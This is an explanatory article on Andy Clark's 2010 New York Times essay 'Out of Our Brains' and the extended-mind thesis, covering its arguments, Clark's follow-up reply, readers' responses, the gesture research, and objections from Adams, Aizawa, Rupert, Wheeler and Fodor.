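# Andy Clark's New York Times essay "Out of Our Brains" (2010)

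## What does the essay argue, and with which examples?

"Out of Our Brains" is a short essay by the British philosopher Andy Clark. The New York Times published it on 12 December 2010 in The Stone, its online philosophy series. Clark argues that the mind is not all in the brain. He claims that some of the activity that lets people think and know things takes place in their hand movements and in the phones and computers they carry.

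Clark's contentious claim is that the work a phone does can be part of a person's thinking, in the same sense that the work of a patch of neurons is. This is stronger than the undisputed claim that devices help us think, as a calculator helps with sums. Clark's view, which philosophers call the extended mind, is that things outside the body can, under some conditions, be parts of a person's mind.

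In 2010 Clark held the chair of logic and metaphysics at the University of Edinburgh. He had been defending the extended mind for twelve years, at greatest length in his book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). Open Culture's *The New York Times Starts New Philosophy Blog* (2010) reported the launch that May of The Stone, the Times's philosophy blog, with the philosopher Simon Critchley as moderator and Arthur Danto and Peter Singer among the promised contributors. The series was to cover "issues both timely and timeless" and ask what role philosophers play in the present century. Daily Nous (2021) reported that the Times discontinued it in May 2021 in a reorganisation of its opinion pages.

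### The argument of 1998

Clark had first set out the view with another philosopher, David Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper starts with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape in imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players use the button to put shapes in place, but they also often press it to find out whether a shape will fit at all, which they could have worked out in their heads.

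Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. The implant's work looks like thinking. But the button does the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it sits outside the skull, which is the boundary in dispute. They conclude that if something outside the body does a job we would have "no hesitation" in calling cognitive if a brain did it, the job is still cognitive, and whatever does it is part of the person's thinking. Later writers call this the parity principle.

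The paper's best-known example is meant to show that beliefs, as well as processing, can extend outside the head. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. If the notebook had listed 51st Street instead, Otto would have gone there, even if everything inside his body had been the same.

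Clark and Chalmers reject the natural objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. They answer that Inga could be described the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it, and that the extra step explains nothing in either case.

They do not let in every notebook. Four features of Otto's case make it a clear one:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it would be relevant;
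- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he automatically accepts what he finds there;
- he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers call it arguable that a person must have accepted the information in the past, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally, but they consider the other features crucial. A diary is less clearly part of its owner's beliefs if the owner often acts without opening it, and a guidebook consulted once hardly counts at all. They expected the internet to lack several of these features for most people.

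Clark kept a version of these restrictions when he later defended the paper in *Memento's Revenge*. There he requires that a resource be reliably available and typically used, that its owner more or less automatically trust the information it supplies, and that this information be easy to reach when needed. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a book on a shelf at home does not. Neither does mobile access to Google, which Clark judges to fail the trust condition. That judgement is relevant to the newspaper essay because the essay mentions iPhones.

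### From brain scans to BlackBerrys

"Out of Our Brains" opens with the brain scans familiar from newspaper science pages. Their coloured "blobs" show where activity is concentrated while a person does a task, such as thinking of nouns or working through a moral puzzle. Each task seems to produce its own pattern, which can suggest that all thinking happens in the brain.

Clark uses the old joke about the drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlamp because that is where the light is. A scanner pointed at the brain will find activity there whether or not things outside the head also contribute to thinking. The joke counters one bad reason for believing that the mind stops at the skull, but Clark needs other examples to argue that it extends further.

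Clark's first example is gesture. He reports psychological work suggesting that moving our hands as we talk helps us think, as well as adding emphasis or helping the listener. In some experiments, people did worse on certain mental tasks when they could not gesture freely. Clark says that no one supposes hand movements hold thoughts by themselves, and that the brain is plainly involved throughout. He uses gesture as a familiar case in which something other than the brain may do part of the thinking, and it is an easy one to start with because hands are at least part of the person.

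Clark then argues that we should expect such cases, because neither evolution nor learning over a lifetime favors a solution that uses the brain alone if a mixture of brain, body and surroundings also works. Clark and Chalmers had earlier illustrated this with swimming. A fish gets much of its efficiency from swirls and eddies in the water, some of which it makes with its own tail, so the fish and the eddies together make up the swimming machine. The essay makes the same point about thinking but leaves out the fish. Clark uses the argument to present mixed systems as normal, and the skull as a boundary that matters more in anatomy than in explaining how our minds were shaped.

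Clark then extends the argument from the body to devices. He says the relevant activity goes on in the muscles of dancers and athletes, and also in "iPhones, BlackBerrys, laptops and organizers". (BlackBerrys were keyboard phones then common in offices, and organizers were pocket devices for diaries and addresses.) These devices are active while their owners work on a problem, but brain scans don't show that activity. Clark suggests that it may sometimes be best to see it as part of a single thinking process that extends beyond the skull and skin.

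Clark uses the word "sometimes", so he isn't claiming that every use of a phone is extended thinking, but he doesn't say which uses are. He lists the devices without saying who is using them or for what, whereas the 1998 paper described a man using a notebook to find a museum.

### The alien in place of the principle

Clark then asks readers to imagine finding the work a device does going on inside an alien's head, as part of its neural processing. If they would count that work as cognitive activity, even if the alien was not conscious of it, then perhaps only a prejudice in favour of what happens inside the biological body stops them from counting it when a device reliably does it for them outside their heads.

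This is the parity principle in popular form. We imagine the process happening inside the head, decide what we would call it there, and then call it that wherever it happens. The phrase "no hesitation" also appears in the 1998 version. The alien has a precedent in *Memento's Revenge*, where Clark added to the Tetris players a Martian born with the machinery for rotating shapes quickly that the future human player has to have implanted. Clark thinks we would say at once that the Martian rotates the shapes in its mind, and so we should be slow to deny the same status to equivalent machinery elsewhere.

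An alien suits Clark's argument better than a human with an implant, because readers have no settled idea of what belongs in an alien's head. They cannot object that the process is unlike anything human neurons do, so they have to ask what it is for, as Clark wants. He also needs the remark about consciousness, because a reader who thinks that all thinking is conscious will find it absurd that any of it could happen in a phone. In 1998 he and Chalmers had allowed that conscious experience might depend on the brain alone, but had pointed out that much of what goes on in memory and language is not conscious.

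With this test, Clark challenges readers who disagree to find a difference between the two cases other than their location.

### Limbs, implants and the missing wire

Clark also argues for the same conclusion by discussing artificial limbs. He says that, with use, a good artificial limb comes to function as part of the body rather than as a mere tool. It does not have to look like the limb it replaces. His example is Oscar Pistorius, the South African sprinter who had lost both legs below the knee and ran on curved carbon-fibre blades, which worked for running without copying the shape of a foot and shin.

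Clark uses Pistorius's running blades to show that a replacement can belong to a working whole without resembling the original. They suit his purpose better than an ordinary artificial leg would, because a phone is nothing like brain tissue, and someone might think this alone rules it out as part of a mind. Clark applies the idea to thought with the term "cognitive prosthetics", meaning non-biological devices that come to work as part of the machinery of a mind. He expects information technology to become more like this as it becomes better suited to what brains need.

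The essay's most explicit argument begins with brain implants. Clark says many people accept that a device wired into the brain could support some of their own thinking. We already accept cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, as real parts of a person's hearing, so we might also accept "silicon neurons" that took over some damaged mental function. He then asks readers to accept two more claims. If non-biological circuits can repair a mental function, they can also extend or alter one. And if a circuit can do this through a wire, it can in principle do it without one. The argument then also applies to what he calls an "explant", a device outside the body, including the kind readers hold in their hands.

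Each concession removes a feature that might have seemed important. Repair restores an ability the person used to have, but it is hard to see why having had it before should determine whether the circuit is part of a mind. The wire only carries signals. Clark thinks what matters is how information flows and changes along the way, whatever it travels through.

Clark counts a notepad among the things linked to the brain without wires, though its only link is that its owner can see it and write on it. So a reader who accepts wireless connections has also accepted eyes and fingers as connections. Clark and Chalmers had earlier directly addressed the objection that Otto perceives what is in his notebook whereas Inga just remembers. They replied that this assumes the notebook lies outside Otto's mind, and they brought up the Terminator, the film robot, which recalls facts by seeing them displayed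 across its field of vision. Nobody would deny that the Terminator remembers. The essay covers the same issue in a few words.

### Avicenna's garments

Clark quotes Avicenna (Ibn Sina), the Persian philosopher and physician (c. 980 to 1037), to answer the objection that a phone cannot be part of me because I can put it down. Avicenna compares our limbs to clothes. He writes that we think of our limbs as parts of ourselves only "because they have been attached to us for a long time", and because we are used to taking off our clothes but not our arms and legs. *These bodily members are, as it were, no more than garments* (Pasanek, 2010) gives the passage in full.

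Clark argues that we never remove the biological core of the mind, so we wrongly assume that it is ours because it stays in place. He says parts form one mind because they work together as an effective whole. If he is right, a detachable part can belong to the mind as much as a fixed one.

Avicenna had a different aim. In a thought experiment, he asks the reader to imagine a person created all at once, fully grown, floating in air, who can see nothing and whose limbs do not touch. This person would be sure of existing without being sure of having a body. Alpina, in *The Soul of, the Soul in Itself, and the Flying Man Experiment*, notes that the experiment appears twice in Avicenna's book on the soul, and takes it to conclude that the human soul is not a body. The floating person does not affirm having limbs, a heart or a brain. Alwishah (2013), in *Ibn Sīnā on Floating Man Arguments*, shows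 that Avicenna attributes our habitual tendency to identify ourselves with our bodies to a "perpetual inextricable relation" between body and self, and thinks that further reflection should correct it. The garments passage very probably belongs to that discussion.

Avicenna and Clark agree that long attachment proves nothing, but they draw different conclusions. Avicenna concludes that even the parts we cannot take off are not the self, whereas Clark concludes that the mind may include some parts we can take off. Clark's use of Avicenna is fair, since he borrows only the point about habit, but a Times reader could easily think that the eleventh-century philosopher shared Clark's view of the mind.

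Towards the end, Clark acknowledges that the idea is old, with versions in William James, Martin Heidegger and others. But he says cognitive prosthetics are now multiplying in a "Cambrian explosion", a comparison with the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. He also offers a weaker claim, that at the very least, minds like ours come from the interplay of brains, bodies and the environments people have designed for themselves. One can accept this weaker claim and still hold that the brain does all the thinking.

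### What the essay leaves out

Clark leaves Otto and Inga out of the essay. He also omits the conditions that Otto and his notebook had to meet, apart from the single word "reliably" in the alien test. He doesn't explain whether a diary checked every hour differs from a web page looked up once, although he had already answered that question in print. By the standard of *Memento's Revenge*, an iPhone might count as part of its owner's mind when it holds the owner's appointments but not when it is searching the web. The essay mentions "iPhones" without distinguishing between these uses.

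The essay does not discuss artificial intelligence. Its silicon neurons are replacement parts for a human mind and do not think on their own. Clark names no search engine, app or other software. The closest thing to Otto's notebook is the notepad, which he mentions once, alongside the BlackBerry and the iPhone, as something a brain can be linked to without a wire.

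## How did readers respond, and what did Clark answer?

Some readers asked in the comments what separates a tool from a part of someone's mind, which Clark had not explained. He replied to them and to others in a short follow-up post on the Times site, *Extended Mind Redux* (2010), on 14 December, two days after the essay came out.

Clark writes that about half the commenters thought the general idea plausible or even obvious, and about half thought it implausible or perhaps "self-evidently false". This is his impression, and he gives no count, though he mentions a "comment 73", so there were at least 73 comments. Even from an exact count, we could learn little about Times readers as a whole, because people with strong views are the most likely to comment.

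When he is optimistic, Clark takes the split as a sign that there is something worth thinking about. In a gloomier mood, he would take it to mean that he hadn't made the idea clear. The gloomier reading has some merit, since readers who found the idea obvious may have been thinking only of the weaker claim near the end of the essay, about the interplay of brains, bodies and environments, while those who found it absurd may have been thinking of the stronger claim about phones. Clark doesn't describe the comments in enough detail for us to tell.

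Clark refers readers who asked about "the thin line between tools and extensions" to David Chalmers's foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, which opens with Chalmers describing how his iPhone has taken over part of his memory. Clark doesn't repeat the conditions he and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook. The closest he comes is saying that a device might become "sufficiently integral" to some of a person's mental performances, but he gives no test for this.

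In the follow-up, Clark also thanks Chalmers for his "big hand" in the 1998 paper. He had not named Chalmers in the essay, where he credited the argument to "myself and others", and he says the omission was an accident.

### Losing a phone and losing a visual cortex

One of the clarifications answers the objection that a person can survive losing a phone but not a brain. Clark agrees, and says he never meant to play down the brain. He then borrows Chalmers's reply that a person can also survive losing a finger, a few neurons, or the whole visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Being able to survive without a visual cortex doesn't mean that a working one isn't part of a person's mental equipment.

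The objection works only if nothing a person can live without is part of that person's mind. The visual cortex is a good counterexample because Clark's opponents, who place the mind in the brain, have to accept it. But a finger is also on the list, and few people would count a finger as part of the mind. So being able to live without something doesn't settle whether it is part of the mind, and Clark still needs another reason to include the phone.

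Clark thinks the objection looks strong because it compares a phone with a whole brain. He asks readers to "turn up the magnification" and see a biological person as "a kind of grab-bag of distinct circuits and capacities". The fair comparison is then between a phone and one of those circuits. A non-biological circuit might count as part of the machinery of a mind if it and the biological core continually affect each other. The brain is still special, because a device can count only through its connection to that core.

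In the essay, Clark had used Avicenna's garments to argue that a part of the mind may be something we can take off. Here he adds the separate point that we may also be able to do without it. People can live without a visual cortex, for example, even though they can't take it off at night as they would a garment.

### The kitten and the machinery

Other commenters said that the mind is probably not a thing, so trying to locate it is pointless. Clark agrees. He compares the attempt to looking for the exact location of a kitten's adorableness. The kitten is entirely physical, but anyone who asks whether its adorableness is in the ears or the paws has misunderstood what kind of word "adorableness" is, an error philosophers call a category mistake.

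Clark wants to locate the physical machinery behind the mind. He says we have a rough, intuitive sense of the capacities we mean when we talk about minds, and we can ask what machinery makes them possible. The commenters had some excuse for missing this, because Clark opens the essay by asking "Where is my mind?", a line from a 1988 song by the rock band the Pixies, and says that the question divides people in his field.

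The new question is easier to work on, since researchers can trace signals and see what happens when a component fails. But the answer depends largely on what counts as machinery. The heart makes thinking possible by supplying the brain with blood, but hardly anyone would call it machinery of thought. A phone might be more like the heart than like the visual cortex. Clark acknowledges this kind of problem, calling it one of the subject's "philosophical hot potatoes." The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing inputs to a thinking system with parts of it, and Clark replies briefly with a comparison to a turbocharged car engine.

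### Consciousness, and the difference from Alva Noë

Some commenters asked about conscious experience. Clark replies that he does not claim that the machinery of consciousness extends beyond the brain, and that he is sceptical of the idea. This fits the essay, where his alien test concerned activity that would be cognitive but not conscious. So a reader who found it absurd for a phone to share in anyone's experiences was objecting to a view Clark doesn't hold.

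Clark says the American philosopher Alva Noë does go that far in his book *Out of Our Heads* (2009), and refers interested readers to it. Others linked the two men. On 13 December a philosophy blog post about the essay, *Andy Clark in the New York Times*, remarked that the essay's title echoed Noë's. In 2009 a reviewer for American Scientist had paired Clark's 2008 book with Noë's and called both men "preeminent expositors" of extended and embodied cognition, while noting the movement's "internal tensions".

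Evidence against Noë's view may not count against Clark's. At the end of December Aizawa disputed a popular piece by Noë in blog posts including *The brain is necessary for our life, but it is hardly sufficient* (2010). He pointed to experiments with neuromuscular blockade, in which drugs paralyse the muscles. He wrote that people's mental life stays surprisingly stable even though their bodies are almost completely paralysed, and he took this as strong evidence that the brain alone is enough for consciousness. Clark could accept that conclusion. He could also accept that a paralysed person, who cannot gesture, goes on thinking, because he claims only that thinking sometimes extends beyond the brain.

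### Other readers

A small exchange took place on xmca, a mailing list for researchers interested in mind, culture and activity. Martin Packer posted a link to the essay and a short passage from it there on 13 December.

Michael replied in the thread *Out of Our Brains*, having followed the link while reading Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s for linked text on computers. Michael wrote that such ideas had been around in computer science for nearly half a century, and that Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, had long ago discussed the computer as a prosthetic for the mind.

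The mention of Engelbart and Nelson was a useful addition, because Clark had said the idea was old but named no computer pioneers among its sources. The claim that they had the idea first is weaker, since an engineer can build computers to strengthen people's thinking without believing that the computer becomes part of anyone's mind. Michael also imagined minds extending outwards and merging with other minds, and he thought this seemed to imply that a mind can separate from the body. Clark does not go that far, and his extended minds all have a biological core.

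Andy Blunden, in the same thread, liked the article and thought its message obvious "to us". He hoped the growing number of such pieces would help turn back what he called "neuromadness". But he suspected a brain scientist would read them as "just charming metaphors" and still believe that the brain does all the thinking. He wanted an article that really challenged the idea that a person is a brain.

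The people Blunden meant by "us" were a friendly audience. In an earlier discussion on the xmca list, *I'm sorry, that's just what my brain thinks!*, one member had complained of "brain chauvinism", the habit of attributing people's agency to their brains. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the essay persuaded scholars more widely. Blunden's doubt deserves more attention because it comes from a sympathiser. A brain scientist can agree that gestures and phones help us enormously and still hold the rival view, called embedded cognition, that all the thinking happens in the brain. The word "metaphors" is a little unfair to Clark, who does give arguments, though they rest mostly on imagined cases and analogies. He was not attacking neuroscience either. Near the end of the essay he says that some of his best friends are neuroscientists and that his partner is a neuro-imager.

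The philosophy blog that noticed the echo of Noë's title called Clark "a superb stylist" with interesting things to say, after some "very middling" articles in the series, but did not discuss his argument. An earlier post on the blog, *Extended Mind Thesis Enters Mainstream* (January 2009), reported that the science journalist Carl Zimmer had written about the extended mind in *Discover* magazine. Zimmer was responding to complaints that technology was ruining people's minds, including Nicholas Carr's argument in *The Atlantic* that the internet was damaging our brains. Some of Clark's readers could therefore have met the idea in the popular press nearly two years before his essay.

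Big Think's *Our New Synthetic Brains* summarized the essay in two sentences and quoted an excerpt. According to the summary, Clark says that iPhones and BlackBerrys "are a kind of cognitive prosthetic". Clark had written, more cautiously, that our technologies are becoming more like cognitive prosthetics. The headline is even less accurate, since he never called a phone a brain.

### Burge on "neurobabble"

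A week after Clark's essay, on 19 December, The Stone published Tyler Burge's *A Real Science of Mind* (2010). Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, does not mention Clark, and there is no sign that he was replying to him. Both men complained about popular reports of brain research.

Burge calls such reports "neurobabble". He objects that finding stronger activity in a brain region during a task describes what happens without explaining it. He also says that individuals, not brains, see and know things. Finally, he complains that the reports have helped bring too much money to immature science.

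Burge would rather see headlines about perceptual psychology, which studies how people and animals perceive their surroundings accurately. For example, we see a stone as the same size from six inches and from sixty yards, although its effect on the retina is very different. He argues that standard accounts of neural patterns cannot explain this, because they do not relate what happens in the brain to the stone.

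Clark objects that brain scans miss activity outside the brain, while Burge objects that they offer the wrong kind of explanation. Burge could make the same objection even if all the relevant activity were inside the skull, so a reader could accept everything in his essay and still think that phones are only tools.

Readers on both sides of the argument about the extended mind welcomed Burge's piece. On xmca, Blunden found its attack on neurobabble "wonderful to read". Mike Cole (2010), in *A real science of mind*, agreed with the attack but noted that Burge did not get as far as culture's role in perception. On his blog on 21 December, Aizawa called the piece "an excellent article" and wanted only more explanation of what Burge meant by representational accuracy. Aizawa was writing almost daily that month against other defenders of the extended mind, but he seems not to have commented on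 Clark's essay.

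## Do the essay's arguments hold up?

"Out of Our Brains" makes the strong claim that a phone or a notepad can be part of someone's mind. Defenders of embedded cognition reject this claim, but they accept the essay's weaker one, that brains, bodies and surroundings together produce minds like ours.

The disagreement is easy to miss because both sides describe the same behaviour. In *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, Wheeler (2013) adapts an example from Clark's earlier work, in which a person doing a jigsaw puzzle turns the pieces in her hands and tries them in the gaps. Both sides agree that this spares her brain some work. On the embedded view, the pieces are objects that her brain uses, but on the extended view, the pieces and her handling of them are part of what does the thinking, in the same sense as her neurons.

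Examples of dependence, however many, don't get us from the weak claim to the strong one. Rupert (2004) argues in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that we need to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He adds that if the two views explain the facts equally well, we should choose the embedded one because it disturbs less of what we already believe. This tie-breaker can't show that the extended view is false. But Wheeler, who thinks the extended view can probably be defended, agrees that its supporters have the burden of proof. Clark therefore needs evidence specifically for the strong claim.

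### What the gesture experiments found

Gesture looks like a good place to find such evidence, because there Clark could draw on laboratory work, much of it by the American psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow. In *Explaining Math* (2001), Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum and colleagues gave adults and children a maths problem to solve, and then some letters or words to keep in mind while they explained their solution. An adult would factor an expression such as x² + 4x + 4, look at some letters, explain the solution, and then recall the letters. The adults could move their hands during some explanations and had to keep them still during others.

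Both adults and children remembered significantly more when they gestured. The letters had nothing to do with the maths, so the gestures are unlikely to have reminded people of them. The researchers concluded that gesturing made explaining the maths easier and left more capacity for remembering the list. The evidence is indirect, since they measured memory for letters and inferred from it how much effort the explaining took.

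Gesturing helps in a way that other hand movements don't, as Cook, Yip and Goldin-Meadow (2012) found in *Gestures, but not meaningless movements, lighten working memory load when explaining math*. The form of the gesture also matters for learning. In *Gesturing Gives Children New Ideas About Math*, Goldin-Meadow, Cook and Mitchell (2009) had some children make correct gestures during a maths lesson, others partly correct ones, and others none. The children who made correct gestures learned the most, and those who made none learned the least.

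The memory benefit does not appear in every task. Overoye and Wilson (2020), in *Does Gesture Lighten the Load?*, kept the method of the 2001 experiment but replaced the maths with verbal analogies, such as "hat is to head as roof is to …". Students solved an analogy, saw six numbers for five seconds, explained their answer to the analogy, and then wrote down the numbers. The experimenters told them to gesture for half of the session and to keep their hands flat on the table for the other half. The 40 students in the analysis recalled 42 percent of the numbers with their hands still and 39 percent when gesturing. In a second experiment, which used consonants instead of numbers, 21 students recalled 38 percent with their hands still and 33 percent when gesturing.

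So gesturing made memory slightly worse. The first difference was less than a fifth of a number per list, and both samples were small. Remembering to gesture may also take some effort, although Cook and colleagues had asked people to gesture and still found a benefit. Overoye and Wilson suggest that people factoring expressions repeat the same steps and can reuse the same gestures, whereas each analogy needs new ones. Someone who circles one hand round the other to explain how a belt resembles the equator may first have to form a vivid mental picture, which is extra work.

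Overoye and Wilson changed the task, so they did not refute the maths result, but they did show that it can't be generalised to all gesturing. Other findings are also mixed. *A Hands‐On Approach to Learning* (2022) cites work by Cravotta, Prieto and Busa in which people retold a story with restricted gestures and their speech did not suffer. None of this contradicts the essay, because Clark mentioned only certain tasks.

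### Does gesture help thinking, or is it part of it?

Wheeler argues that even if the helpful effects are real wherever researchers have found them, they don't show that gesture is part of thinking. If gesturing frees capacity for remembering letters, it has presumably taken over some of the brain's work. Similarly, Wheeler used to memorize important phone numbers and now keeps them in his phone. This may free his brain for other things, but that alone is no reason to count the phone as part of his mind.

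Wheeler also considers an experiment by Broaders and colleagues (2007), who asked children to gesture while explaining their answers to unfamiliar maths problems. Some children who could not solve the problems showed correct strategies with their hands that they did not put into words. They were also more likely to learn from a later lesson than children told not to gesture. He points out that the children's brains may have worked out the strategies unconsciously, in which case the gestures revealed the thinking but were not part of it.

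That explanation fits the 2009 lesson less well, because the experimenters chose the gestures, so the children were not simply displaying strategies they already had. Making the movements seems to have taught them something. But a defender of embedded cognition can say the children's brains learned from the movements, much as they might have learned from a diagram.

A test score seems unlikely to decide between the two views, because both predict that people will do worse without a useful gesture. Pouw, de Nooijer and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a more embedded/extended perspective on the cognitive function of gestures*, reviewed a large body of this research and expressly declined to choose. One study they describe comes closer to what Clark wants. People had to work out which way the last in a row of interlocking gears would turn. Those who could gesture tended to trace each gear's movement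 with their fingers, while those who could not were more likely to find the rule that every second gear turns the same way. Gesture changed how people solved the problem, although the gesturers did no better. But a tool can also change someone's method, as a calculator changes how a person multiplies.

The essay's move from hands to phones faces a further difficulty. Even if gestures turned out to be part of thinking, hands belong to the body, so we might conclude that the mind includes the body but stops at the skin. On this view, which Wheeler calls the "radical embedded view", no phone would be part of the mind. To include phones, Clark needs an account of why gesture counts that also applies to things we carry.

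### The pencil and the turbo engine

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that Clark's account of why such things count as part of the mind rests on a fallacy. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is "coupled to the mathematician". Being coupled to something means interacting with it causally, and their "coupling-constitution" objection is that this does not make one thing part of the other. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, interact with it closely and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

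Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, which follows their chapter in the same collection, answers the joke with a similar one about a single neuron in a monkey's visual system. Nobody believes that the neuron thinks there is a spiral in front of the monkey, but it is still part of the monkey's mind, because a part of a thinking system need not itself think. Clark adds that he and Chalmers never said that any connection was enough, and that they spent much of their 1998 paper on the conditions Otto's notebook had to meet.

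Those conditions rule out the pencil, but they don't explain why meeting them should make a notebook part of Otto's mind rather than just a very convenient tool.

Adams and Aizawa say that whether a process is thinking depends on the nature of the process itself, so we need a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes something thinking. They propose two conditions. First, thinking must involve content that does not depend on convention. The word "dog" means dogs because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about dogs needs no such agreement. Second, thinking consists of particular kinds of causal process that, as a matter of fact, occur in brains and not in tools. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what thinking is.

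Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, relied on the first part when he reviewed Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* for the London Review of Books in 2009. Fodor says that the entries in Otto's notebook have meaning only because Otto meant something when he wrote them. Their content comes from Otto's mind, so it gives no reason to count the notebook as part of his mind.

In his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark argues first that a part need not have every property that the whole requires. A moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, but we don't demand this of each part of the agent. Similarly, when Otto reads an entry and acts on it, the whole process involves content of the right kind, in Otto's brain. Second, Clark imagines Martians who can store images of printed pages in their heads and read them later. The words on those pages have only conventional meaning, but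 he thinks we would readily count the stored images as part of the Martians' minds.

The Martian example challenges the critics, who must either accept that a mind can contain conventional symbols or deny that something inside a head is part of the mind. A critic might still distinguish remembering what a page looked like from remembering what it says. The Martian stores an image of the page, and perhaps it doesn't believe what the page says until it reads that image. That would be a problem for Clark and Chalmers's claim that Otto has a belief about the museum's address before he opens his notebook.

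One point in the second part of the proposal is now out of date. Adams and Aizawa argued that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while electronic devices cannot, because the two process information differently. Phones and computers can now do both. They may do so differently from brains, but the critics can no longer cite the lack of these abilities as evidence.

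In his follow-up post, Clark gives his best-known answer to the charge that he confuses inputs to thinking with parts of it. In a turbocharged car, the engine's exhaust drives a turbine that increases the engine's power by up to around 30 percent, by Clark's estimate. The exhaust is both an output of the engine and an input to it, and it is surely part of the machinery that generates the power. Clark thinks gestures and written words work the same way. We produce them while thinking, and perceiving them drives further thinking.

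Wheeler accepts part of this. The analogy shows that an input can also be part of a mechanism. But both sides already agree that gesture belongs to a loop that improves thinking. They disagree about whether the whole loop does the thinking or the brain does it with help from the rest of the loop. We can agree on what belongs to the engine because we know what power is and can measure it, but there is no such agreement about thinking.

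Wheeler offers a rival analogy. Some rowers train on indoor machines that measure the forces they produce and immediately show them on a screen. The rowers adjust their stroke in response, which changes the display. This is also a loop in which people's own outputs come back to improve what they do, but Wheeler doubts that anyone would call the displayed figures part of the change in the rower's body. His comparison is not exact, though, because thinking is a process, while a change in the body is a result. It is less odd to say that the display is part of the process of training.

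Clark has also suggested that it matters whether a loop exists for the sake of the thinking. If rain on a window happened to set a helpful rhythm for someone's thoughts, he wouldn't count the rain as part of that person's mind. But if a robot had evolved to spit water at a metal plate on its body to produce the same rhythm, he would count the spitting as part of the robot's mind. Wheeler replies that natural selection also designed the heart, and the heart doesn't think. Even when we know that something was designed to do a job, we still need to know whether that job is thinking.

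The turbo engine analogy also fits some devices in the essay better than others. Drafting an argument on a laptop closely resembles the exhaust loop, because the writer reads and changes sentences they have just written. But someone who looks up an unfamiliar address on an iPhone receives information that someone else produced, so Clark needs a different argument for that case.

### Notebook memory and brain memory

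Clark also argues from the parity principle, which the essay presents through the example of the alien. This argument works only if the process in the device and its counterpart in the head are alike in the ways that matter, and Rupert says notebooks and biological memory are not.

He draws on standard memory experiments. In one, people learn pairs of names, such as those of married couples. The experimenter then says that the couples have divorced and remarried, and people have to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first list, because having learned that John was married to Sally makes it harder to learn that he is now married to Mary. Someone who writes the new pairs in a notebook doesn't have this trouble. In another experiment, people remember the pair "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking the words than if they read someone else's.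 With a notebook open in front of them, they should do equally well either way.

Rupert did not run these experiments with notebooks, but his predictions are hard to doubt. He also mentions that we keep track of a long conversation without effort, whereas a person who tried to do it by writing everything down and leafing back through the pages would bring the conversation to a halt. Since memory scientists want to explain such things as speed of learning and interference, Rupert concludes that the notebook and the brain's memory belong to different kinds.

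Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa is also relevant here. He claims that the notebook plays the role of a belief, meaning that its information is ready to guide what Otto does, and that for this purpose nothing else matters, so the two need not be alike in detail. This argument has some merit. If doctors found a woman who learned the second list of couples as easily as the first, we would say that she had an unusually good memory, not that she had none.

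Rupert anticipates an answer of this kind. We could define memory as any way of storing and retrieving information, which would include notebooks, but he doubts that scientists could explain much with so broad a category. They would still have to describe how Otto interacts with his notebook in order to explain why he behaves differently from someone who remembers. Rupert's objection is strongest if the extended mind is a scientific hypothesis, as its supporters often present it. It is weaker against a claim about what belief is, since we attribute beliefs to people every day without knowing how quickly they learn lists.

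He also objects to that claim, using the example of telephones. In 2004 anyone with a phone could call directory enquiries, get a number, and trust it. If three of the four conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for Otto were enough for belief, a caller already believed the correct number of everyone listed, which is absurd. The fourth condition, that the person consciously accepted the information in the past, rules this out. But conscious acceptance happens inside the person, so this condition gives the inner mind a special authority, and it becomes natural to describe the phone as something the mind uses.

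The objection is stronger for an iPhone, which gives its owner access to most of the world's published information. Clark would not want to include all of it, since he says in *Memento's Revenge* that mobile access to Google fails the trust condition. But the essay's readers had only the example of the alien to guide them. Wheeler, who defends a version of the parity principle, thinks it can't work without a mark of the cognitive, because otherwise we can't tell which differences matter. Clark has preferred to rely on our rough, everyday sense of what counts as thinking. Fodor thinks this doesn't help, because someone who believes that mental events are internal will deny that anything outside could be one. He grants that this denial begs the question against Clark, but says that the parity principle begs it against those who hold the internal view.

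### From the wire to the notepad

The essay's other main argument moves from a wired brain implant to a wireless one. That step seems right in itself. If surgeons replaced a wire in a working implant with a radio link that carried the same signals, it would be strange to say that the patient's mind had shrunk.

A notepad is different because its owner has to look at it, read it, and understand it. Fodor thinks this separates Otto from Inga, who doesn't consult her memory the way Otto consults his notebook. If she first had to remember that she remembered the address, she would need another memory to find that one, and so on without end. Otto needs memories in his head to use his notebook, whereas Inga can remember without a notebook.

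Fodor is right about the extra step, and Clark and Chalmers were too quick to treat the two cases as the same. But the notebook could still be part of Otto's mind, because one part of a system can depend on another without the reverse being true, and Clark has always said that his extended minds have a biological core. Fodor does show that a reader can accept the wireless implant as part of the mind without accepting the notepad. He also warns against arguing by small steps, since someone can go from poor to rich that way and there is still a difference between being poor and being rich.

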